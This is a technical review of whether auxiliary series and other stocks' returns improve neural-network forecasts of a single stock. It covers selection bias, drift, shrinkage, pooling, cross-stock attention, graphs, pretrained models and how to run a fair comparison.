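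Pooling also reduces the error that an extra input adds. If 100 stocks all respond to an index in the same way, a pooled model can estimate one coefficient from all their data. But stock returns are correlated. If the noise in any two stocks had a correlation of 0.3, the 100 stocks would be worth only about 3.3 unrelated ones, and the error added by the index would fall from 0.08% to 0.025%, rather than to a hundredth of its size. If the stocks respond differently to the index, the shared coefficient will be wrong for most of them.

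The same trade-off applies to networks, though no equally simple formula describes it. In an LSTM with 64 units, each auxiliary series adds 256 weights, 64 for each of the three gates and 64 for the new content. The effective number of parameters is lower, because small starting weights, early stopping and penalties limit how closely the network can follow the training data. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey, recommends such limits for very noisy data, along with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Even with these limits, a network flexible enough to find a real nonlinear lead can also fit a spurious one.

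### Picking the best of many candidates

The drawbacks above apply to series that the analyst chose before looking at the data. Suppose instead that the analyst computes the lagged correlation of 500 candidates with the target and keeps the strongest. If all 500 are useless, a typical correlation will be about 0.03 in either direction, but the largest will be around 0.09. The selected series will then seem to explain 0.8% of the variance, more than three times the true gain in the running example.

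If the series from the running example were included with those 500 useless ones, it would rank first only about 8% of the time. The other 92% of the time, the analyst would add a useless series. A useless series chosen in advance raises the squared error by 0.08% on average, but one that ranks first in the search raises it by about 0.85%, because it was selected for an unusually large coefficient that will not persist in later data.

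A shorter list of candidates makes a true lead much easier to find. The best of five useless candidates has a correlation of only about 0.04, so a series that truly leads the stock with a correlation of 0.05 has a fair chance of ranking first. This is a practical reason to start with customers, suppliers or large firms in the same industry.

The search must also use only the training data. Suppose an analyst has ten years of data, fits the model on the first five and tests it on the last five, but picks the series with the strongest correlation over all ten. With 500 useless candidates, the chosen series will have a correlation of about 0.065 over the decade, partly because of the test years. The average test R² will then be about +0.3%, which is better than the +0.17% that least squares gets from the real series in the running example. If the analyst picks the series using only the first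 five years, the average is −0.85%, which is the true effect of the search.

In a walk-forward test, which repeatedly fits a model on past data, forecasts the next period and moves forward, the analyst therefore has to repeat the search inside every training window. The analyst also has to choose the number of lags, the size of a penalty and any list of "leading" stocks inside each window, so the list can't come from a chart of the whole decade. If the repeated search picks a different stock in every window, the earlier picks were probably due to chance.

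### When the relation changes

A correctly estimated lead may also weaken after training. If the model uses a coefficient $b$ and the true coefficient in the new period is $\beta_{\text{new}}$, the gain before estimation cost is

$$2b\,\beta_{\text{new}} - b^2$$

With $b = 0.05$, the gain is 0.25% if the true coefficient stays the same. If it falls by half, the gain is zero, and estimation error makes the forecast 0.08% worse than one without the series. So the lead can persist with the right sign and still be of no use to a model trained on the older data. If the relation reverses, the forecast is 0.75% worse before counting estimation error.

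Shrinkage protects against this with very little loss of accuracy. If the estimated coefficient is halved and the relation stays the same, the net gain is still about 0.17%, because the lower noise makes up for the weaker response. If the relation falls by half, the halved coefficient still improves the forecast by 0.04%.

The best-known evidence that drift can favour simpler models comes from outside the stock market. In *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off*, Han, Ye and Zhan (2023) compared two ways of forecasting a group of series. A joint ("channel-dependent") model forecast every series from the past of all of them. A separate ("channel-independent") model forecast each series from its own past, using the same weights for every series, which amounts to pooling.

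The study compared joint and separate forecasts using seven methods, from a linear model to transformer neural networks. Its nine datasets included road traffic from 862 sensors, electricity use by 321 customers, electrical transformer temperatures, weather, flu cases and the daily exchange rates of eight countries. Forecasting the series separately reduced mean absolute error by an average of between 20%, for the linear model, and 34%, for a simple neural network. Separate forecasting was more than 10% better in 92 of 120 comparisons, and joint forecasting was better by that much in only four.

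To explain this, they compared each series' correlation with its own past in the training and test periods. The weights of a joint linear model depend on all of these correlations and on those between series. The weights of the separate model depend only on the average of the series' correlations with their own past. In seven of the nine datasets, that average changed less between the two periods than the correlations of most individual series did.

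Han and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between capacity and robustness. They fitted each linear model once on the training data and once on the test data. The joint model had the lower error when fitted on the test data, so it had more capacity. But its two versions differed from each other much more than the separate model's did, usually by over ten times as much.

Some of that gap, which Han and colleagues attribute to drift, must be estimation error. Coefficients from two finite samples would differ even if nothing had changed, and the joint models had many inputs. A linear model that uses 96 past values from each of 321 electricity customers has 30,816 inputs, more than the 26,304 hours in the whole dataset.

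The joint models also improved a lot when Han and colleagues had them forecast the change from the last known value and added a penalty on squared weights. With the best of seven penalty sizes, this version had a lower squared error than the separate model in 12 of 15 comparisons. Choosing the penalty by its test result is a form of selection, but a fixed penalty of 0.001 would still have given a lower error in 11. On the weather data, the linear joint model's squared error fell from 0.142 to 0.132, against 0.169 for the separate model. The other series in that dataset contained useful information, and the penalty let the model use it with less noise.

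The exchange rates are the most similar of the nine to share prices, and their results are less encouraging. For forecasts 48 days ahead, the linear model's squared error was 0.119 when fitted jointly, 0.051 when fitted separately and 0.042 with the two heaviest penalties. A very heavy penalty on changes pushes the forecast towards the last known value, so the best model was close to a no-change forecast. These results don't support using one currency to forecast another.

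Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that the separate models in such comparisons benefit from shared weights, so the comparisons mix the effect of sharing weights with the effect of ignoring other series. To measure how much sharing weights can matter, they gave each series a few weights of its own in an otherwise shared transformer. The squared error fell from 0.151 to 0.136 on the electricity data but rose from 0.392 to 0.417 on the traffic data, although neither version used other series as inputs.

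The 2023 result is good evidence against joint models with huge numbers of unpenalized weights, but much weaker evidence about adding one index to a pooled model of many stocks, because that keeps the shared weights and adds only a few new ones.

### Learning from many weak series at once

Hundreds of auxiliary series together might help even if no single one helps much. Researchers have been debating whether a model can learn from so many series, mostly in forecasting monthly returns.

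Shen and Xiu studied linear models in which the true effects are so weak that a forecast of zero is hard to beat. They proved that ridge regression can beat it with a suitable penalty, which can be found by testing different penalties on held-out parts of the training data. The LASSO, which penalizes absolute rather than squared coefficients, could not beat the zero forecast with any penalty. Fitting the data without a penalty did much worse than forecasting zero.

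In the search among 500 candidates, the LASSO has trouble separating the real series from the useless ones. A penalty high enough to drop useless series with chance correlations of up to 0.09 will also drop a real one with a correlation of 0.05. A lower penalty keeps the real series along with many useless ones. Ridge regression avoids this tradeoff by keeping every input with a small coefficient.

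In 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 500 observations and 300 inputs that together explained 5% of the variance, ridge regression beat a forecast of zero in at least three-quarters of the datasets. The LASSO forecast exactly zero in 360 datasets and did worse than the zero forecast in at least a quarter. Similarly, small neural networks usually beat the zero forecast when trained with a penalty on squared weights, but did notably worse with a penalty on absolute weights.

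Shen and Xiu then tested the methods on two sets of real returns. They used 16 financial and economic indicators to forecast the US market's yearly return from 1965 to 2021, and 920 inputs to forecast monthly returns on individual US stocks from 1987 to 2021, pooling more than 6,200 stocks in an average month. The table shows out-of-sample R², measured against a forecast equal to the average past return for the market and a forecast of zero for individual stocks.

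| Method | Market, yearly | Individual stocks, monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Network, penalty on squared weights | 1.41% | 0.26% |
| Ridge regression | 0.80% | 0.19% |
| Network, penalty on absolute weights | −10.31% | 0.14% |
| LASSO | −12.19% | 0.10% |
| Least squares | −81.08% | −1.25% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the differences are far smaller for individual stocks, where even the LASSO did better than zero. This is probably because pooling millions of examples makes a weak effect much easier to estimate. Pooling may also help explain why the LASSO worked in the study of one-minute returns described earlier, where a stock's own past already explained 7% of the variation. However, most of the 920 inputs come from the company's own characteristics, so these results are about weak inputs in general, not other stocks' returns.

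Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better. The error formula, which goes to infinity as the number of inputs approaches the number of days, does not apply beyond that point. With more inputs than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and a "ridgeless" regression uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. This works as a kind of shrinkage, and the error can fall again as the model grows.

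In its most striking result, *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* uses only 12 months of training data to forecast the next month's return on the US stock market. It turns 15 variables into as many as 12,000 inputs by taking sines and cosines of random combinations of them. The discussion-paper version credits the trading gains largely to a "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

This does not directly contradict Shen and Xiu's finding that ridgeless regression fails with weak signals. A larger model can improve on a smaller one and still have a higher squared error than a forecast of zero. If every forecast is ten times too large, a strategy that trades in proportion to its forecasts has the same Sharpe ratio, but the squared error is much higher.

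Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the 12-month model did not learn from its inputs at all. Whenever a regression of this kind has more inputs than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_{j,t}\, r_{t+1-j}$$

The weight $w_{j,t}$ on a past month's return depends on how closely the inputs available before that return resemble today's. Most of the 15 variables, such as the dividend yield, change slowly, so the most recent months get the largest weights and the forecast assumes that recent returns will continue. When the variables become more volatile, all past months resemble today less and their weights shrink. The method therefore produces a momentum strategy that takes smaller positions in turbulent times, whether or not such a strategy makes money.

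Nagel supports this with several tests. The first compares the model with 12,000 inputs to a hand-made rule, which applies steadily declining weights to the last 12 returns and divides the result by the variance of the inputs. The rule had an information ratio (the average return not explained by market exposure, divided by its volatility) of 0.39, against 0.26 for the model. Both made almost all their gains before the 1970s.

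Nagel then altered the market returns so that rises tended to reverse. The large model still followed a momentum strategy and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19. In a third test, Nagel randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to the 15 variables, which destroyed most of the information they could contain about returns but kept their persistence and volatility. The information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23, which strongly suggests that the model had not learned from those variables.

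Twelve observations also determine the coefficients in only 12 directions, however many inputs there are. Nagel calculated that with 12,000 relevant inputs and no noise, the yearly Sharpe ratio could reach only about 0.10, while the reported ratio was around 0.30.

Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that recent criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity and discuss how large models learn from small samples. According to Nagel, they also tested artificial inputs, and the gains disappeared. But those inputs had constant volatility, so the test removed the volatility timing along with the information. Nagel's sign-flipping test separates the two and seems more convincing to me.

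*Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) examines what random-input models of the same type, fitted with a ridge penalty, can achieve when signals are weak. Below a certain penalty, the model cannot beat a forecast of zero, however strong the signal is. If the relation drifts, the model needs a stronger signal to beat that forecast. If the signal is weaker in the new data than in training, the resulting distortion grows with the number of random inputs, so it is worst in the largest models.

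*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses models with up to 20,000 random inputs to estimate a lower bound on the true predictability of returns. Returns can be more predictable than a low out-of-sample R² suggests, because the model may have had too little data to learn the relationship. Shen and Xiu derive a similar gap between true and achieved predictability. With uncorrelated inputs, the best ridge regression has an out-of-sample R² of about $(T/k)(R^2)^2$, where $T$ is the number of observations, $k$ is the number of inputs and $R^2$ is the share of variance the inputs truly explain. This is why 200 inputs with a true R² of 0.25% achieve only 0.004% out of sample. The remaining predictability doesn't help a forecaster if no model can learn it from the available data.

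For an analyst with 1,250 days of data on one stock, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nagel accepts that a large model with suitable shrinkage will often beat a small one that leaves out relevant inputs, but disputes that it can do so with very little data. The momentum effect is less of a concern when the inputs are other stocks' daily returns, which do not persist the way dividend yields do, but the limit on sample size still applies.

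Suppose 500 uncorrelated series together explained 1% of the variance of next-day returns, four times as much as the single series in the running example. The best ridge regression would gain about 0.02% from them, compared with 0.19% from the single series if it were chosen in advance. Adding hundreds of weak series with a strong penalty is therefore fairly safe but barely improves the forecasts for one stock, and adding them without a penalty makes the forecasts much worse. If the useful part is something the series have in common, the analyst can do better by averaging them into one index before training, so that the model has only one extra coefficient to estimate.

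## Ways to feed other stocks into a network

An analyst can feed other stocks into a network in several ways. Their returns can sit next to the target's in an LSTM's input, or serve only as extra training examples (pooling). Attention layers and graphs combine information across stocks inside the network, and some pretrained forecasting models take a group of series as joint input without being trained on them. The designs differ in how many weights each extra stock adds and in how easily they fit chance patterns. Much of the evidence comes from networks that rank hundreds of stocks against each other, which is a different task from forecasting a single stock.

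### Extra inputs to an LSTM

Stacking puts several series side by side in the LSTM's daily input $x_t$, with the stock's own return first, then the index's, then perhaps a competitor's. Every gate computes a weighted sum over all of them. For the gate that sets how much old content stays in the cell, the formula is

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the network's previous output, $W_f$, $U_f$ and $b_f$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. The matrix $W_f$ has one column per series. A sharp fall in the index can therefore clear out part of what the cell holds about the stock's own past. An ordinary regression can only add the index's effect to the stock's own, unless the analyst writes in an interaction between them.

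A useless series adds noise because it enters the same sums, where its random moves disturb the gates that hold the stock's own history. Each series also adds its own weights to every gate.

In *StockBot*, Mohanty, Vijay and Gopakumar (2022) gave an LSTM trained on energy companies one extra input, the volume of Google searches for a company's name followed by "stock". The forecasts for Exxon Mobil had relatively large errors, and they suspected there was too little search data to prevent overfitting. This is weak evidence against stacking, because the study forecast price levels and some of its scores are hard to believe. For Microsoft, the single-layer network had a mean squared error of 0.0167 when it received the true price every day, and only 0.0054 when it ran for 200 days on its own forecasts. True prices should make the task easier, so a low error in this test probably has little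 to do with skill.

One practical problem with any stacked network is that its inputs may be in different units. An index level of 6,000 will dominate a return of 0.01 in the weighted sum, so each column should hold returns divided by their standard deviation in the training period.

The other problem is that each column is tied to one company. If that company merges or leaves the exchange, the column goes empty and the analyst has to retrain the network. The network also can't forecast a different stock, because that stock has different competitors. Defining columns by role, such as "largest customer" or "largest firm in the industry", avoids both difficulties and lets the analyst combine stacking with pooling.

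### Pooling

In a pooled network, other stocks matter only during training. An analyst can still add the index's return as another input column, with the same value for every stock on a given day.

When one network is trained on many stocks with squared error, it mostly fits the volatile ones, because a stock with a daily standard deviation of 4% contributes about four times as much to the total error as one with 2%. Dividing each return by the stock's recent volatility fixes this. If stocks respond differently to the index, a network with shared weights can learn those differences only when its inputs include something that distinguishes the stocks, such as size or trading volume.

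Rahimikia and colleagues ran the largest test of pooling, using daily returns from 94 countries and regions over 34 years. All their models forecast each stock from its own past. They compared public pretrained models used zero-shot, the same models after further training on returns ("fine-tuning"), and models of the same design trained from scratch on financial data.

Fine-tuning helped less than one might expect. It raised the R² of Chronos from −46.86% to −17.02% with five past days as input, and from −2.49% to −1.85% with 252 days, but lowered it slightly from −1.37% to −1.89% with 512 days.

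The table shows how well the models ranked US stocks. Each Sharpe ratio is calculated before trading costs, for a portfolio that every day buys the stocks with the highest forecasts and sells short those with the lowest. All models used the past 512 days of data, except that the fine-tuned model's figure is its best with any window length.

| Model | Training data | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, large | General public data | 2.92 |
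| Chronos, large | General data, then fine-tuned on returns | 0.07 |
| Chronos, small | Financial data only | 5.42 |
| TimesFM | US financial data only | 3.62 |
| TimesFM | Global returns and company characteristics | 7.62 |
| CatBoost | Financial data only | 6.39 |

TimesFM is another pretrained model, and CatBoost is the tree-based method from the earlier comparison. Training on financial data brought Chronos close to CatBoost. Fine-tuning the public version removed almost all of its ranking ability, even though fine-tuning had lowered the squared error in most windows.

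TimesFM's gain from global data is weaker support for using other stocks than it looks, because much of it must have come from fixing badly scaled forecasts. The gain included a rise in R² of 13.47 percentage points, but an R² for daily returns can hardly be more than a fraction of a percent above zero. The US-only version's error must therefore have been at least 12% larger than the benchmark's.

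Rahimikia and colleagues then added synthetic series to the training data instead of company characteristics and found comparable gains. These series contain no information about any company, so at least part of the benefit comes from the amount and variety of training data. But volume can't explain all of it, because the public version of Chronos was also trained on a very large collection of series and still ranked stocks much worse than the version trained on returns. Some of the conventional models also got worse when the data expanded from US to global stocks.

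Pooling is most attractive for a company with a short history. In each of five industries, Mohanty and colleagues trained a network on the other large companies, then forecast one they had left out. They report that networks trained on weakly correlated industries gave worse forecasts. Their scores have the problems described above, but the set-up is sensible for a newly listed share.

### Attention across stocks

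An attention layer works on many stocks at once. For each stock $v$, the network computes three vectors from that stock's recent data: a query $Q_v$, a key $K_v$ and a value $V_v$. It then replaces the description of stock $u$ with a weighted average of all the values:

$$z_u = \sum_{v=1}^{N} \alpha_{uv} V_v, \qquad \alpha_{uv} = \operatorname{softmax}_v\!\left(\frac{Q_u \cdot K_v}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

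Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and the softmax function makes the weights positive and sum to one for each $u$. If the query of a small chemicals company matches the key of a large one, the small company's forecast will draw more on the large company's data. The same matrices produce these vectors for every stock, so the layer has as many learned weights for 3,000 stocks as for 300, which is a big advantage over stacking.

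The weakness is that with 300 stocks, the network has to set 90,000 attention weights every day, one for each pair, from very noisy data. Averaging can also blur the differences between stocks that the forecast is meant to capture.

*Nyström Attention Matches Full Attention for Cross-Sectional Stock Prediction* (Guo, 2026) gives the most thorough test of such a layer. It examines the components of MASTER, a 2024 transformer that has become a standard comparison in stock ranking. MASTER first rescales each stock's inputs using market index data, then applies attention over time within each stock, and finally across stocks. The main tests used about 300 large Chinese stocks over 619 test days. The networks forecast a four-day return that begins one day after the forecast. The table gives averages over four seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds.

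| Version of MASTER | IC | Rank IC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.057 ± 0.008 | 0.066 ± 0.003 |
| No attention across stocks | 0.050 ± 0.001 | 0.052 ± 0.002 |
| Attention only to correlated stocks | 0.045 ± 0.004 | 0.049 ± 0.002 |

The paper's abstract attributes 25% of the network's predictive value to the layer, but that figure comes from one favourable seed. Over four seeds, removing the layer lowers the IC by about 12%. The complete network's IC varies so much between seeds that this difference is less than two standard errors. The drop in Rank IC is nearly eight standard errors, so the layer almost certainly improves the network's ranking of stocks in this test period.

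The drop is unlikely to come from the smaller size alone, although removing the layer also removes 42.5% of the network's parameters. Another of Guo's variants kept the layer but gave every stock the same attention weight. In the one seed tested, its IC was 0.049 and its Rank IC 0.051, about the same as without the layer. The benefit therefore seems to depend on which stocks get more weight.

The network spreads its attention almost evenly, as if each stock drew on 278 of the 300. It gives slightly more weight to pairs of stocks whose returns are less alike. Across 73,910 pairs, the correlation between attention and the similarity of returns was −0.61, and it barely changed when Guo controlled for industry, market exposure and volatility. Within single days the correlation was weaker, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all 619 days.

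This contradicts the usual reason for such layers, which is that a stock's forecast should draw on the stocks most closely related to it. The test with correlated stocks is further evidence against this reasoning, since restricting attention to them gave a lower IC than using no attention across stocks. Restricting attention to stocks in the same industry also did badly in a single seed, with an IC of 0.044.

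One explanation, noted earlier, is that a closely related stock's same-day return mostly repeats what the target stock's own return already contains. Guo suggests that the network picks out stocks with complementary behaviour. The largest pattern in the attention weights accounted for about 80% of their deviation from equal weighting and roughly tracked volatility, so the layer may mainly separate calm stocks from volatile ones.

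The attention weights also change quickly, and after 20 trading days they had almost nothing in common with the earlier ones. When Guo froze them at their average over the test period, which no real forecaster could know in advance, the layer lost about half of its benefit for Rank IC and about 90% for IC. A fixed list of related stocks would probably fail to reproduce most of what this layer does.

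MASTER's use of market indices seems to matter less. Removing the step that rescales inputs by market data lowered the IC from 0.0646 to 0.0622 in one seed. The complete network's IC varies by 0.008 between seeds, so the step's true effect could easily be zero.

Guo then tried about 3,500 Chinese stocks, using a smaller network and 17 inputs per stock. A plain LSTM that processed each stock separately had an average IC of 0.043 over four seeds. Adding attention across stocks gave 0.037, and adding a graph gave 0.034. The graph version had the highest Rank IC, 0.063 against 0.056, but no version was significantly better than the plain LSTM on either measure.

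With four seeds, the test could detect only large differences, so the extra layers might still help a little. It also changed the stocks, inputs and network together, so it is hard to attribute the result to the larger market alone. A test with about 800 stocks compared two kinds of attention with each other, not with a network that had none. Still, a plain pooled LSTM is a hard benchmark to beat.

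Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Task Learning with Liquidity-Aware Signals for Stock Forecasting*, found a somewhat larger benefit. Their network applies attention across stocks on each past day before it combines information across days, so it can detect links that lasted a day or two. It forecasts trading volume and volatility as well as returns. On the same Chinese index, with test data from 2017 to August 2020, removing the attention across stocks lowered the average IC over three runs from 0.0575 to 0.0493, the largest drop from removing any single component.

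Attention across stocks helped less in a simpler network that lacked the volume and volatility forecasts and the layers that share information between them. It raised the IC only from 0.0489 to 0.0528. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored slightly higher in the same comparison, at 0.0538.

Yang and colleagues describe their model's attention as sparse and selective, whereas the weights in MASTER are nearly even. The two findings may not conflict, because Yang and colleagues show this for one stock on one day in March 2020, during the pandemic crash.

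In a 2025 working paper, Bryan Kelly and co-authors put a transformer inside an asset-pricing model, which looks for a portfolio that explains why some stocks earn more than others on average. Each stock's weight in the portfolio can depend on other companies' characteristics as well as its own. They report much smaller pricing errors than those of earlier machine-learning models. This supports sharing information between stocks to explain differences in average returns, which is a very different task from forecasting tomorrow's return on one share.

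### Choosing leaders every day

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaLag*, built a network that searches directly for stocks that lead a given target stock. An LSTM first summarizes each stock's recent history. The network then compares the target's latest summary with every other stock's summaries from each of the last several days, scores each combination of stock and lag, and keeps the two with the highest scores. It averages the actual price and volume data of those two stocks on those days, weighted by score, and passes the result to a small network that makes the forecast.

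They trained it on all US stocks from 2010 to 2018, used 2019 to 2021 for tuning, and tested it on 2022 and 2023. The table compares its IC with that of similar networks that used the target's own past. (In this study the IC is a correlation of ranks.)

| Inputs | Network | S&P 500 | NASDAQ | NYSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and volume | Two leaders | 0.0261 | 0.0279 | 0.0197 |
| Prices and volume | Own previous day | 0.0233 | 0.0250 | 0.0194 |
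| Returns only | Two leaders | 0.0211 | 0.0251 | 0.0208 |
| Returns only | Own past, best lags | 0.0133 | 0.0181 | 0.0151 |
| Returns only | Own previous day | 0.0059 | −0.0032 | 0.0028 |

This is some of the best evidence for multivariate networks on daily data. Inputs from other stocks gave better forecasts than the target's own past in all three markets, and by a wide margin when returns were the only input. With price and volume data the advantage was small, and on the NYSE it almost disappeared.

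Two years is also a short test for differences of this size. In Guo's data, the daily IC had a standard deviation of about 0.15. If US stocks are similar, an average over 500 days has a standard error of about 0.007. The difference between two networks tested on the same days is less uncertain, but a gap of 0.003 could still be luck.

The comparison doesn't fully separate other stocks' information from the target's own, either. The final forecast uses only the leaders' data, but the target's history helps to choose the leaders. If stocks that have just fallen get one leader and stocks that have just risen get another, the forecast will differ between the two groups even if neither leader's data helps predict the target. Replacing the leaders' data with data from random stocks, while keeping the same groups, would show how much this matters.

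The chosen lags raise the same doubt. Each lag from one to nine days accounted for about 10% to 12% of the choices. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the network adapts to changing conditions. But random choices would also produce an even spread, and a lead caused by slow news should be stronger after one day than after nine. The choice of leaders was far from random, however, since only about 38 different stocks were used as leaders for all S&P 500 targets on an average day.

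Lists of leaders based on past correlations did much worse. The best of them had an IC of 0.0059 on the S&P 500 and 0.0001 on the NYSE, well below the IC from using only the target's own past. This fits the earlier finding that a lead can fade between training and use.

### Graphs

A graph network replaces the attention weights with a list of links that the analyst supplies, such as links between companies in the same industry. The network then combines each stock's description with those of the stocks it is linked to. This sharply reduces the number of pairs of stocks the network has to compare, and lets the analyst use knowledge that isn't in the price data, such as which companies supply which.

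The results can depend heavily on the choice of links. In *GAPNet*, Niu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested one graph network on 1,026 NASDAQ stocks with eleven graphs, using a trading strategy that bought the five stocks with the highest forecasts each day. The strategy's annualized return in 2017 was 21% with links between companies in the same industry, 44% with links taken from Wikipedia data, and 10% with both sets of links. With a graph that joined stocks with similar price movements, the return was 26% with five neighbours per stock, 5% with ten and 36% with twenty.

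This pattern has no obvious economic explanation. The IC was between −0.002 and 0.006 for all eleven graphs, so the network had almost no ability to rank stocks in general. The returns of five stocks over one year are mostly luck. An analyst who tries eleven graphs and reports the best will have an impressive backtest but probably no useful forecast. This is the same selection problem as with the 500 candidate series.

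Niu and colleagues let the network revise the graph during training. This raised the annualized return to 47% and the IC to 0.0068, compared with an IC of 0.0055 for the best fixed graph. The IC is the more informative measure, and it improved very little.

### From ranking many stocks to forecasting one

Almost all the results for attention and graphs come from ranking. The difference matters because a stock's return has two parts:

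$$r_{i,t+1} = m_{t+1} + s_{i,t+1}$$

where $m$ is the average return of all stocks that day and $s_i$ is the amount by which stock $i$ does better or worse. Adding the same number to every forecast leaves the correlation across stocks unchanged. A network can therefore have a high IC without any ability to forecast $m$. Yang and colleagues even subtract each day's average from the returns before training. Their network can forecast that one stock will do better than another, but not whether either will rise.

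In Guo's result for even attention weights, about 98.7% of the attention layer's output was the plain average over all stocks. This average is useless for ranking because it is the same for every stock, but it is essentially an index, which many analysts want to add when they forecast a single share. The ranking tests can't show whether it improves single-share forecasts.

The training objective also matters. When Zhou and colleagues trained their network to minimize squared error instead of ranking mistakes, its IC fell to between −0.002 and 0.002 in all three markets, probably because market-wide moves are large and nearly unpredictable and so dominate the squared error. Yang and colleagues' network also minimized squared error and still ranked stocks well, but its target excluded the market's move. A network trained with squared error to forecast one stock's full return is in the same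 position as Zhou and colleagues' network, because its target includes the market's move.

Squaring the IC gives a rough idea of how much the reported gains would matter for one stock. If the forecasts have the right scale, this square is about the share of the variance in $s$ that they explain.

| Test | IC without other stocks | IC with other stocks | Extra variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
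| Guo, MASTER | 0.0500 | 0.0570 | 0.07% |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.0493 | 0.0575 | 0.09% |
| Zhou and colleagues, S&P 500, prices and volume | 0.0233 | 0.0261 | 0.01% |
| Zhou and colleagues, S&P 500, returns only | 0.0133 | 0.0211 | 0.03% |

The largest of these is only about a third of the 0.25% in the running example. They are even smaller as a share of the stock's total variance, because $s$ is only part of the return.

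These figures may also be too high. A network can get a high IC by recognizing that some kinds of stocks, such as those with low volatility, usually do better than others. That difference is nearly constant for any one stock, so it doesn't help predict which days will be good. But a small or thinly traded stock could show a much stronger lead-lag effect than the average stock.

Small gains matter more to someone who trades many stocks. The portfolio based on Zhou and colleagues' network had a Sharpe ratio of 2.1 on the S&P 500 because it held about 100 positions a day, whose random gains and losses partly offset each other. Daily bets on a single stock would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.41 before costs with an IC of 0.026, compared with 0.37 with the IC of 0.023 from the stock's own past.

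### Groups of series in a pretrained model

The pretrained model Chronos-2 first standardizes each series with its own mean and standard deviation and compresses extreme values, which mostly removes the units problem of a stacked LSTM. It then cuts each series into short blocks of consecutive values and turns each block into a vector.

Its group attention mixes blocks from the same period across different series, but only among series with the same group number. To get univariate forecasts for three stocks, the analyst numbers them 1, 2 and 3. Numbering them all 1 produces a joint forecast. The order of the series within a group makes no difference.

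A series can play three roles in a group.

| Role | Future values in the input | Use of its forecast | Example for a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint target | Blank | The analyst wants it | A second share to forecast |
| Covariate known only in the past | Blank | The analyst ignores it | The S&P 500 |
| Covariate known in the future | Filled in | None needed | Day of the week, scheduled earnings date |

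In the first two roles, the model receives a series' history with the future left blank. The roles differ only in whether anyone uses the extra forecast, so calling the S&P 500 a joint target instead of a covariate won't change the forecast for the share. A covariate known in the future differs from both because it contains facts about the day being forecast. No other share's return can play that role, because nobody knows it in advance.

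*Chronos-2* tests how much joint inputs help by running the same model with and without them. One of its benchmarks has 100 forecasting tasks from many fields: 32 with a single target, 26 with several targets and 42 with covariates. Forecasting several targets jointly gave only modest gains. The paper suggests that a long enough history of one series often contains most of what the related series would add. Even when it forecast each series separately, Chronos-2 beat Toto, a pretrained model designed for joint forecasts, on the tasks with several targets.

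Covariates brought the largest gains, but the paper doesn't separate covariates known only for the past from those also known for the future. Of its 42 tasks, 33 are in energy or retail, and 28 of those have at least some covariates known in advance. One task is to forecast German electricity prices from official forecasts of the next day's demand and wind and solar output. Another is to forecast a drugstore chain's sales from its planned promotions and holidays. Inputs like these may well help a great deal, but the future prices of other stocks are never known in advance.

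Grouping separate series also produced clear gains when their histories were short. This resembles pooling, except that the model uses information from the other series when it forecasts rather than during training. A newly listed share might benefit, but a share with 1,250 days of data has less to gain.

Chronos-2 learned to combine series from artificial data alone. Its developers generated separate series and then imposed relations on them, including some in which one series leads another. If most of those lead relations had correlations well above 0.05, the model's forecasts may rely too heavily on chance patterns in share prices. The limits on sample size described earlier also apply to it.

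Choosing the group of input series carefully can help in other fields. *TopoBrick* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used Chronos-2 to forecast sensor readings in three buildings. A language model read a map of each building's equipment and picked sensors with a physical connection to the target, such as the unit that supplies a room's air. Chronos-2 also received weather forecasts where relevant. Compared with giving Chronos-2 only the calendar and the target's past, these inputs reduced the mean absolute error by 3% to 9% in one building and by 5% to 7% in another. In the third, the error fell by 2% for forecasts six hours ahead and rose by 1% for those a day ahead.

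Adding randomly chosen sensors consistently raised the error in one building. Among networks trained on each building, one that forecast each sensor from its own past alone nearly always beat those that received all the sensors. These results support the earlier advice to choose a few series for a stated reason.

The gains also depended on what drove each sensor's readings. In one building, errors for the temperature of supplied air fell by about 20%, because other sensors measured the equipment that controlled it. In another, errors for electrical power rose by 3% to 6%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to people switching things on and off, which no sensor recorded in advance. A share price is more like the power reading, because tomorrow's change depends mostly on news that no other price reflects today.

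## Setting up a fair comparison

To test whether an index helps forecast a stock, an analyst trains one network on the stock's own history and another on the same history plus the index, then compares their out-of-sample errors. The two setups must differ only in the added series, because other differences can hide a small gain or create a false one. In the running example, the true gain is 0.25% of the variance, and a different learning rate or a few extra months of training data can easily change the error by more than that.

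### What to hold fixed

Both arms need the same target, such as the return from today's close to tomorrow's, and the same training and test days. The days can easily differ because a foreign index has different holidays and software often drops every row with a missing value, which leaves fewer days in the arm that includes the index. To prevent this, researchers can build one table with all the series, drop the incomplete days once, and then delete columns to make the univariate arm. Both arms also need the same look-back window (the number of past days in each input) and the same number of stocks in the training data.

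Using the same network settings for both arms can be unfair. A network with more inputs usually needs a stronger regularization penalty, so settings tuned for the univariate arm put the multivariate arm at a disadvantage. It is better to tune each arm separately, with the same number of trials, the same ranges of settings and the same validation days. The analyst then freezes each arm's best settings before the final runs.

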